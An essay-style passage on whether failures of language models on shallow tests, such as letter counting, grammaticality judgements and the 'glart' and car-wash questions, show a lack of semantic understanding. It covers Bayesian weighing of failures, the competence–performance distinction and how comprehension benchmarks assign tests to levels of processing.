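# What null results on shallow tests show about semantic understanding in language models

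## Null results, shallow tests and semantic understanding

Large language models produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. Researchers disagree about whether they understand the language they process. Part of the evidence comes from tests that look easy, such as counting the letters in a word or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Models sometimes fail these tests, and some researchers take the failures as a sign that the models lack something basic.

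In one such case from 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked leading models to pretend that "glart" names a group of alien creatures and can also refer to the action of pleasing. They then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The answer depends on which of the five words can be nouns and which can be verbs. Based on this and other, more ordinary items, they concluded that language models "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure".

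Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, objected to the question itself. Although both are professional linguists, neither was sure how to answer it. The prompt leaves open whether the verb takes an object, and whether its subject is the one pleasing or the one being pleased. The two also typed the prompt into the newest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and found the answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended, and added that the answer might change if "glart" didn't work like English "please". Futrell and Mahowald admit they cherry-picked the item, and they don't generally endorse judging models by one-off prompts. Still, the original failure could reflect the models' grammar, the wording of the question, or the limits of the particular models Murphy and colleagues tested.

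A failure like this is a null result, a test outcome that shows no sign of the ability or effect the tester was looking for. The glart question is also a shallow test, a behavioural task aimed at surface form or minimal processing, such as spelling, counting, grammaticality or one-sentence questions. Knowing what a language model does when it answers helps us interpret a null result on a shallow test.

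### From tokens to answers

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the string "So long and thanks for". Software splits the string into tokens, gives each token an index number, and replaces that number with a long list of values that a neural network can compute with. The network receives these values instead of the token's letters, which matters for spelling tests. It then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary.

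The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A token w with score u(w) gets the probability p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The system needs a rule for picking a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives repeatable but dull text. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to its probability, add it to the text, and run the network again on the longer text, repeating this until they draw a token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature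 of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 100, the four words are about equally likely.

Sampling makes a model harder to test because each answer is only one random draw. At a temperature of 1, the toy model ranks "all" first but produces another word 56% of the time.

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model to continue. The model answers a question by continuing a text in which the question has just appeared, and how well this works depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it may continue an instruction instead of following it, which can look like stupidity. When someone told an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it replied "The small dog crossed the road." That is a good continuation of the text, so the reply doesn't show how much French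 the model had learned.

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses and then on people's preferences between responses. A reasoning model is also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. One product can offer several of these behaviours. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, has pointed out that ChatGPT users can choose between an "instant" setting and one that thinks for longer. A report that ChatGPT failed a test is therefore incomplete unless it names the setting used.

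### What a null result looks like

The most familiar null result is a score at chance. Guessing on a question with four options earns 25 percent on average, so a model that scores about 25 percent has shown no sign of the ability being tested. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, describe how BERT, an early language model, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments until Niven and Kao added altered copies of the items, each with one piece negated, so that particular words no longer revealed the answer. Its score then fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another, using items on which the overlap in wording pointed to the wrong answer. BERT scored well below chance, which suggests that it was following a bad rule rather than guessing.

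A null result can also mean finding no difference between two conditions. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the human brain, whose language areas respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. People can still tell sense from nonsense, but Casto and colleagues infer that these areas don't check sentences against knowledge of the world, and that other parts of the brain may. Similarly, when two conditions look alike in some measurement of a language model, the measurement may have missed the place where the difference shows up.

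The remaining kind of null result comes from a model's internal processing rather than its answers to questions. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces intermediate values called activations. Researchers can record these for many sentences and train a second, much smaller model, called a diagnostic classifier, to predict some property of the sentences from them. The classifier is linear if it uses only a weighted sum of the activations. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain the method with a story from psychology in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. A diagnostic classifier can be trained to predict from the activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it really is. If it does no better than guessing, the result is null.

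Researchers often call diagnostic classifiers "probes", but they also speak of probing a model by asking it questions, so a "shallow probe" might be either a simple classifier or an easy question. The two can give opposite results. A model may answer wrongly even though its activations carry the right information. Conversely, van Duijn and colleagues warn that a classifier may read information that the model itself never uses. Calling the task a "shallow test" and the small trained model a "diagnostic classifier" avoids this confusion.

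### What "understanding" could mean

Bender and Koller set the most demanding standard. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey or get done. Understanding means recovering i from e. Intents concern something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world. Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same across occasions, but Bender and Koller argue that this must also connect to something outside language, because it must be possible to check it for truth. A system trained only on text is given the expressions without the intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

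Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

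Bender and Koller argue directly from the training data to their conclusion, without relying on the GPT-2 reply or any other test result, which makes the argument hard to refute with a test. They discuss translation systems that learn from unpaired text in two languages. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on actual translations, this would seem either to contradict their thesis or to show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A reader who accepts the second explanation can apply it to any other task made of text. Bender and Koller predict failure on text-only tests and could explain success without abandoning their thesis, so such tests have little power to settle whether a model's words refer to the world.

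Developers have changed how they train models since 2020. Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems that learn only by predicting strings, and they allowed that photographs or records of interaction could supply some of what such systems lack. Many current models take in images, and some run code and get feedback on whether it fails. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument, though they note that the feedback still reaches the model mostly as text. Bender has not softened her view, and in 2025 she and Hanna wrote that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes this line and disagrees with it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes the milder position that models can "understand"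 language abstractly, but have learned to talk about quenching a thirst without ever having been thirsty.

A rival account places meaning in the relations between concepts, and so in the inferences they support. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that "justice" refers to no object and that "perpetual motion machine" cannot refer to one, yet both terms have meaning. Their best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be microscopic, or exist only online, and people who have never considered these possibilities still know what a stamp is. They know that you pay for it and attach it to a letter, which then gets delivered. A model with those relations has some of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill don't say it has all of it; they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They insist that nobody can tell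 from a model's training data or architecture which relations it has learned. To find out, someone has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even an inferential theory needs some contact with the world, because a sentence like "this is a cat" has to link perception to language. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

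The inferential account has a large practical advantage for testing because it can be checked with text alone. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) focuses on whether a system can draw inferences from representations that encode meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) treats competent paraphrase as a sign that a model represents meaning at some level. For most of the disputed tests, the relevant sense of semantic understanding is the ability to use what expressions mean, as shown by correct inference, paraphrase, question answering and sensitivity to what is possible.

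Casto and colleagues draw the line between shallow and deep understanding differently. Shallow understanding means recognising the words, working out how they fit together, and building an approximate meaning from knowledge of how people talk. Deep understanding requires the brain's language system to export the result to other systems, which model the places, objects and minds involved. One of their examples is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine at first but makes no sense. They regard early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest case of systems that processed language only shallowly. They are more open to the possibility of deep understanding in later models, some of which develop separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking even when trained only on text.

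Casto and colleagues use "shallow" to describe a way of understanding, but in "shallow test" the word describes a task, which can still call for deep understanding. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports on a question that circulated online by early 2026, which asks whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Nearly every major model failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Every word in the question is easy, but answering it requires picturing the situation and seeing that the car has to get there too. So a text-only test can bear on deep understanding. It is hard to say how strongly, because, as Casto and colleagues concede, there is no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour.

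### From one failure to "language models cannot"

People draw conclusions of very different strength from results like these. The weakest, that this model failed this task, is hard to dispute if the tester names the version, the prompt and the settings.

Saying that a model lacks an ability is a much stronger claim than saying it failed a particular test, because it covers every fair way of asking. It requires some reason to think that nothing else caused the failure, which is why linguists distinguish competence from performance. In an example from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a model misreads a contract clause in which an ordinary-looking term has a special, narrow meaning, but answers correctly when shown the contract's own definition. The model could apply the clause all along but lacked the definition, though its error would still matter to anyone relying on the answer.

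The strongest conclusion is that language models cannot have the ability, including models nobody has built yet. No number of failures can establish this without an argument about how the models work or learn, such as the one Bender and Koller offer. Online reactions to the car wash question tended to leave out such an argument. IBM quotes one user who took the failure to show what an LLM "can't" do, and another who dismissed the question as a "Stupid and unclear example."

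Futrell and Mahowald find the same leap in academic writing and name two versions of it. The "String Statistics Strawman" is the idea that a system trained on strings can represent only the statistics of strings. They compare it to concluding that people, who learn language from sound, can represent only sound. The "As Good As It Gets Assumption" treats the limits of research on today's models as limits in principle. The glart question shows how quickly that assumption can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's answer refutes the claim that no language model could answer the question correctly, but it doesn't help determine whether the models of 2025 lacked the ability or had it and failed to show it.

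## When failure is evidence that an ability is absent

Anyone who concludes from the glart question that the models of 2025 had no grasp of grammar is relying on a short argument:

1. The model failed the test.
2. A system with the ability would have passed.
3. So the model lacks the ability.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are true. Premise 1 is usually easy to check against a transcript, so most disputes about failed tests are about premise 2.

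With a shallow test, premise 2 combines two claims. Suppose a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" and someone infers that it doesn't understand English. That person assumes that anything able to understand English can count letters. This is an example of the prerequisite assumption, that a system with the deeper ability must also have the shallow one. The person also assumes that anything able to count letters would have answered this question correctly, with this wording and these settings. The prerequisite assumption is false for people, since adults who never learned to read can understand spoken English well without being able to say how many r's are in "strawberry".

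In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out a more careful version of the argument. If a capability is enough for a type of task, a model that has it should do well on tasks of that type, so failing one should lower our confidence that the model has the capability. This applies only when the capability really is enough for the task. A model may receive "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and understanding English isn't enough to count letters that the model never receives. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this kind of counting mistake to a limit of perception. They conclude from a failure that the ability is absent only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it.

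They also conclude only that we should be less confident that the model has the ability, not that the model lacks it. How much less confident depends on the test.

### How much a failure should change our confidence

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Write A for "the ability is absent", C for "the ability is present" and F for the failure. In terms of odds, the theorem is

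P(A | F) / P(C | F) = [P(A) / P(C)] × [P(F | A) / P(F | C)]

The left side is the odds of absence after the failure. The right side multiplies the prior odds of absence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the failure is if the ability is absent than if it is present.

Premise 2 means that P(F | C), the probability that a capable system fails, is zero. If that were true, a single failure would show that the ability is absent. But a capable system can fail through bad luck in sampling alone, so the tester needs to know how often that happens.

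Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that the ability is absent, and a system without the ability fails 95% of the time. If a capable system fails only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a failure raises the probability of absence to 0.95. If a capable system fails 70% of the time, perhaps because the wording is confusing, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and the probability rises only to about 0.58. The model may give the same wrong answer in both cases, so the tester also needs to know how often capable systems fail, which the transcript doesn't show.

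Failing a fair test is weaker evidence that a system lacks understanding if understanding doesn't require the tested ability. Suppose that systems that can spell fail a spelling test 5% of the time and systems that can't spell fail it 95% of the time. If half of the systems that understand English can't spell, then systems that understand English fail the test half the time. Suppose also that systems that don't understand English fail it 95% of the time. A failure is then only 1.9 times as likely from a system that doesn't understand English as from one that does, so it raises the probability that understanding is absent from 0.5 to about 0.66.

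Repeating a weak test helps if the failures are independent, meaning that once we know whether the ability is present, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Five independent failures, each with a ratio of 1.36, multiply the odds that the ability is absent by about 4.6, which raises the probability to about 0.82. But if all five questions share a confusing format, and the format caused the first failure, it will probably cause the other four, whether or not the system is capable. Those four failures then have ratios close to 1, and the probability stays near 0.58.

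A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* described an extreme case involving GPT-3. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, so a model that answers a question wrongly once will do so every time, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. Asking the question a hundred times at that setting gives no more information than asking it once.

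The starting probability matters too. A reader persuaded by Bender and Koller might start with a probability of 0.9 that the ability is absent, and an enthusiast with 0.1. A failure with a likelihood ratio of 1.36 would move them to 0.92 and 0.13, about as far apart as before. A failure with a ratio of 19 would move them to 0.99 and 0.68.

Not everyone accepts that this arithmetic captures how scientists use missing evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer discusses researchers who study the Earth's distant past and argue from missing evidence even though they seldom had much chance of finding any. Brewer thinks such arguments are justified because they help to investigate auxiliary hypotheses, which are the other assumptions that connect a theory to the evidence. By that standard, a failed test of a language model is useful if it prompts someone to check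 the tokens, the prompt and the settings. That seems a good reason to publish the failure, but it doesn't raise the figure of 0.58.

### Competence and performance

Long before language models existed, linguists had to deal with capable systems that fail. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker who never forgot anything, got distracted or made mistakes. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and linguists have to work out the underlying rules from it.

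Chomsky also warned that speakers can be wrong about their own language, because they are unaware of most of the rules they follow. This matters for tests like the glart question, which ask the speaker to judge a sentence, because a speaker can misjudge a construction and still use it correctly.

The psychologist Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so. To tell such cases apart, Firestone borrows a method from psychologists who study infants and animals. They look for an obstacle that might be blocking the ability, remove it, and test again.

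Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that the toys will fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which suggests that they already knew about gravity.

The same method can also strengthen the case that an ability is absent. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. A chimpanzee with a capacity for language would be less likely to fail at signing than at speaking, so Nim's failure was stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack this capacity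 than other chimpanzees' failure to speak.

Firestone's example of a machine failure that counts as evidence that an ability is absent comes from image recognition. Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

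Firestone then considered whether something other than a missing ability could explain the networks' failure. Kim and colleagues had ruled out poor acuity. The networks had the same two response options as people. The pictures didn't obviously favour humans, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can manage similar tasks. Firestone granted that some other test might reveal the ability, and limited the conclusion to networks of the kind tested.

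### What can hide an ability in a language model

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't depend on whether a model "knows" anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call the assumption that failure always means a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", and they describe three kinds of obstacle that it leads people to miss.

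The most familiar reason a model can fail a test despite having the ability is an auxiliary demand, which is a task requirement beyond the ability being tested. For example, saying which of two sentences is better English requires an explicit judgement as well as sensitivity to grammar, and models often do better when researchers measure that sensitivity directly. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

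People can disagree about whether a skill that a test requires is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as the average person, or better, on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and point out that people also have to keep track of steps but can look back at the alphabet as they go. Someone who thinks analogy is largely a matter of applying a rule to unfamiliar material could still say that Lewis and Mitchell tested the right thing.

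A model may also lack the computation it needs. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that does a fixed amount of processing for each token. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that must answer immediately cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more processing. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can do more processing without writing more, by repeatedly refining its internal state. One test sentence described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement the model favoured "jars", and a test that stopped there would have recorded a failure of common sense. After more rounds it favoured "glow sticks".

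The remaining obstacle is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Nanda and colleagues studied transformers learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. During training the network developed a general method for solving these problems, but the answers it had memorised earlier interfered, and it kept doing badly on new problems until further training removed those answers. For a while, the network had the ability but failed the test. This is unusually direct evidence of hidden competence, because the researchers found the method inside the network. But the network was trained for a single kind of sum, and finding the equivalent in a large chat model is much harder.

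Psychologists use the distinction to explain both successes and failures. A student may pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models apply the distinction "almost exclusively" to successes. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human qualities. They don't support the complaint with a count of published studies, but Firestone had the same impression of research comparing people with machines.

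Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related complaint that critics examine a machine's score closely but pay little attention to how they chose and scored the human equivalent, and may overestimate what people can do. For example, Grzankowski and colleagues note that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

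Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees his injured son says "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer in a version where the mother had died instead. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't understand questions. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the parallel only suggestive, and concede that people may be less prone to the surgeon mistake. They also accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that an ability is missing.

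### Can sampling prove absence?

Gwern, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 in 2020, defended it with the slogan "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Sampling means running the model and reading its output. Gwern had often seen people post a "failure" of GPT-3 that their prompt or settings had caused. He compares this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the psychologist and can easily fail on purpose, but would struggle to ace the test by accident. On one benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Gwern writes that what matters is "whether any prompt works". The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) states more bluntly that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

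Gwern's claim is partly right. A single example can show that some prompt works, but showing that none does would require ruling out endlessly many prompts. The arithmetic also supports his claim for the kind of test he had in mind, an open question that capable systems often get wrong. In the earlier example, capable systems passed 30% of the time and incapable ones 5%. A pass is six times as likely from a capable system, so it raises the probability that the ability is present from 0.5 to 0.86. A failure raises the probability that it is absent only from 0.5 to 0.58.

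Other tests behave differently. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each row starts from a probability of 0.5.

| Test | Capable systems fail | Incapable systems fail | Probability of absence after a failure | Probability of presence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, clearly put | 5% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Open question, confusingly put | 70% | 95% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
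| Yes-or-no question, clearly put | 5% | 50% | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Many grammaticality tests ask yes-or-no questions, which a system without the ability can answer correctly half the time by guessing. On these tests, contrary to the slogan, a failure is more informative than a pass.

It is too strong to say, as a general rule, that failing a test is no evidence that an ability is absent. If systems with the ability pass the test more often than systems without it, they also fail it less often, so a failure is more likely when the ability is absent (a likelihood ratio greater than 1). Anyone who treats a pass as evidence of the ability must therefore treat a failure as evidence of its absence, even if that evidence is slight.

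If researchers look for any prompt that works, enough attempts will also produce a pass by luck. If an incapable system has a 5% chance of passing on each try, twenty independent tries will produce at least one pass 64% of the time. Ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost certainly include a correct one. A prompt that works should therefore keep working on new questions, and it shouldn't give away the answer.

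### Which failures would count

Taken literally, Gwern's rule would make it impossible to test any claim that a model lacks an ability. A program that prints random words fails every question about French, but under the rule no number of failures would show that it doesn't know French. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence has a similar problem, because a defender of the model can always propose conditions slightly more ideal than the ones the tester used. They avoid the extreme position by treating both successes and failures as defeasible evidence, which further facts could overturn. But a defender who appeals to hidden competence should still say which failures would change their mind.

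Gwern doesn't stick to the slogan either, since he drew a conclusion about absence from GPT-3's failure on parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. The model's probabilities for the two possible answers stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added to the prompt, and he saw "no trace whatsoever" of learning from them. His conclusion is better supported than most because he looked at the probabilities themselves, so unlucky sampling can't explain the result. Even partial learning should have moved them a little.

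He also says that before announcing a failure, critics should consider whether the prompt or the settings are to blame, look at where the answers go wrong, and try a variety of strategies. In his experience, most of GPT-3's errors came from one of four causes: too little room for context, a poor prompt, tokenization that hides information the model needs, or unlucky sampling. A list like this makes claims of inability testable again, because each explanation a critic rules out lowers the chance that a capable model would have failed.

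*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by making the standard part of the definition of competence. A competent system must meet a specified condition across an elementary family of tasks, so a system that fails on the family is not competent under this definition. Even strong models failed to meet the condition on the ordering problems tested, although they did reasonably well within a certain range of complexity. A later model might score better by handling a wider range and still not be competent across the family.

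The study's definition of competence makes it testable, but sets a demanding standard. A person who loses track of a very long ordering problem would also fail to meet it, and Chomsky would attribute that failure to the person's memory. The models' failure shows that they lack competence as the study defines it. Whether they lack the ability to reason about order in the ordinary sense depends on how complex a fair test should be.

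Claims about what no model could ever learn from text are harder still to test. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott considers the theory that understanding some sentences requires simulating the experience of seeing or doing what they describe. If a model trained only on text solves a task that supposedly needs such simulation, the task doesn't need it. If the model fails, the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Trott adds that a model could, in principle, learn from text to solve any task that a tester can put entirely into words, perhaps by a different method from the one people use.

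For claims about a particular model, the tester still needs some idea of how often a capable system would fail. One way to estimate this is to use a positive control, a case in which the ability is known to be present. Suppose a model fails a prompt about a subtle point of grammar. The tester can use the same wording to ask about an error that the model reliably avoids and corrects in ordinary use. If the model fails there too, the wording is probably at fault. If it passes, the original failure is better evidence that the model hasn't mastered the subtle point. This control doesn't show whether a system could understand the sentence without mastering that point.

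## How tests are assigned to levels of language processing

Whether a model can misjudge a subtle point of grammar and still understand the sentence depends on how the abilities behind different tests relate to one another. Researchers usually arrange these abilities in levels, with letters and word forms at the bottom and a speaker's unstated meaning at the top. In these terms, the prerequisite assumption is that a system working at one level must also have mastered the levels below it.

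### One item for each level

The lowest level is characters, tested by questions such as how many r's "strawberry" contains. The next is word forms, which the psychologist Jean Berko tested in children in 1958. She showed them a drawing of a creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and had them finish the sentence "There are two ___." The children had never heard "wugs" before, so those who said it must have been using a rule for plurals.

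The benchmark BLiMP (Warstadt et al., 2020) tests syntax with minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets an item right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The Word-in-Context benchmark (WiC) tests word meaning by having models judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Bed", for example, has different senses in "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". Other tests use phrases. *The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) had models judge whether noun pairs such as "beach ball" and "ball beach" make sense.

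For whole texts, *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) distinguishes questions about what a text states from questions about the situation it describes. In its example passage, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, wanders off and ends up in a forest. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is a question of the first kind, and "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" is one of the second. The expected answer to the second question is that the princess would soon be caught, which the passage never says.

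The top level concerns what a speaker implies. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score of a song. Readers infer that the singing was bad, because the reviewer avoided the word "sang". *Manner implicatures in large language models* tests these inferences, which depend on odd wording. Google's Gemini correctly classified 28% of the sentence pairs with such implicatures, against 48% of a comparison set. But the task was to name the relation between two sentences, so a model could infer that the singing was bad and still pick a label that linguists would reject.

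### Kintsch's three levels

The upper part of this scheme comes largely from research on how people read. The psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed that readers form three representations of a text. The surface form contains the text's words, phrases and syntax. The textbase contains its propositions, which are the individual things the text states, and the local links between them. The situation model is a coherent picture of what the text describes. It draws on the reader's background knowledge and represents time, space, causes, intentions and objects.

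In the princess passage, a reader needs the surface form to see that "the princess" is the subject of "climbed". The textbase records that the "she" who went into the forest is the same princess. The situation model records that she got away because nobody was awake to stop her.

Memory experiments support the distinction. In 1990 Kintsch and colleagues had people read short stories, then asked them at various delays whether they had seen particular sentences. Memory for the exact wording was gone after four days. Memory for the propositions faded more slowly, and memory for the situation hardly faded at all. So four days after reading a story, a person would fail a shallow test of its wording but still know what happened.

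Kintsch's levels don't form a strict sequence. Readers start by decoding the words, but as Sugawara and colleagues explain, they keep revising the propositions as they connect them to one another. Sugawara and colleagues use the levels to organise tests, and don't argue that machines should read the way people do. They complain that most benchmarks barely test the situation model.

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) turned the situation model into a checklist of what a reader should know about a story: where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes it, and why the characters act as they do. They proposed making this list before writing any questions, because they thought test designers were choosing questions that looked difficult. Question writers also skip facts that seem too obvious to ask about, although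 a reader who lacks those facts hasn't understood the story. In one of their stories, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A full explanation of why he does so includes the facts that things left outside in the rain get wet and that most dogs prefer to stay dry.

Dunietz and colleagues then wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from a collection of English exams, and reworded each question at least once. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored 82% on the collection's own questions. On the new ones it scored 37%, compared with 15% for guessing and an average of 96% for two people. When they counted a question as correct only if every version of it was answered correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the people's to 93%. XLNet beat chance, so this isn't a null result, and the test covered only two stories. But the exam score had clearly overstated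 how well XLNet followed a story.

### Keeping a test on its level

A question tests a level only if a system has to work at that level to answer it. Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge that their question about where the princess wandered may not meet this condition, because a reader could answer it by looking for a place name. They cite a finding that more than 90% of the questions in SQuAD, a popular reading benchmark, required only one sentence of the passage. On some other benchmarks, systems did well without seeing the passage at all. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that during training, models first learn the questions that can be answered by shortcuts, and that a large share of such questions keeps them from learning to answer the harder ones.

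One remedy is to remove the feature that a question supposedly tests and see whether people can still answer. For example, if a question is meant to require working out whom "she" refers to, the designer can replace the pronouns with dummy nouns. If people still answer correctly, the question doesn't require them to work out the pronouns.

Designers can also write wrong answers that look right. Wang, in *Do Language Models Know What Words Mean?*, took 713 phrases such as "bad debt" and asked four models whether a definition was true of a phrase. Some definitions were correct. Others belonged to a different phrase with a similar meaning, so that a vague association with the topic wouldn't be enough to reject them. GPT-2 rejected 93% of the swapped definitions, but it also rejected 90% of the correct ones. Gemma-7B accepted 92% of the correct definitions and 83% of the swapped ones. With two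 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 switched to accepting almost everything. Wang thinks it was copying the last label, but the last example was labelled "False". Neither model's score on one kind of definition means much without its score on the other.

The wug test and the glart question use nonsense words to keep a model from relying on what it remembers about real ones. This adds an auxiliary demand, since the model has to take in a new word and use it straight away. New combinations of familiar words avoid most of that demand. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models questions like the one in the title about adjective-noun pairs, many of them new to both people and models. The largest models they tested drew human-like conclusions when the context settled the answer, including for pairs the models hadn't seen.

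Tests also need to control for word frequency. If a grammar test happens to put rarer words in the ungrammatical sentences, a model can pass by preferring common words, which it saw far more often in training. BLiMP largely avoids this problem because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. The Two Word Test reverses phrases, so both versions contain exactly the same words.

### The Two Word Test

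Riccardi and Desai started from 2,160 noun pairs in *Noun–noun combination* (Graves, Binder and Seidenberg, 2012). For that study, people rated how much sense each pair made as a single concept, from 0 ("makes no sense") to 4 ("makes complete sense"). The instructions gave "goat sky" as an example of a 0 and "computer programmer" as an example of a 4. Many of the low-rated pairs were ordinary phrases with the nouns reversed. Riccardi and Desai dropped 392 pairs with middling ratings, which left 1,768.

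They chose nouns so that grammar couldn't reveal the answer. "Ball red" is wrong because English puts the adjective first, but no such rule excludes "ball beach". To judge it, a reader has to know what the words mean and whether the combination names anything. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) makes a similar point with "apartment dog", which readers can interpret only by using what they know about apartments and dogs.

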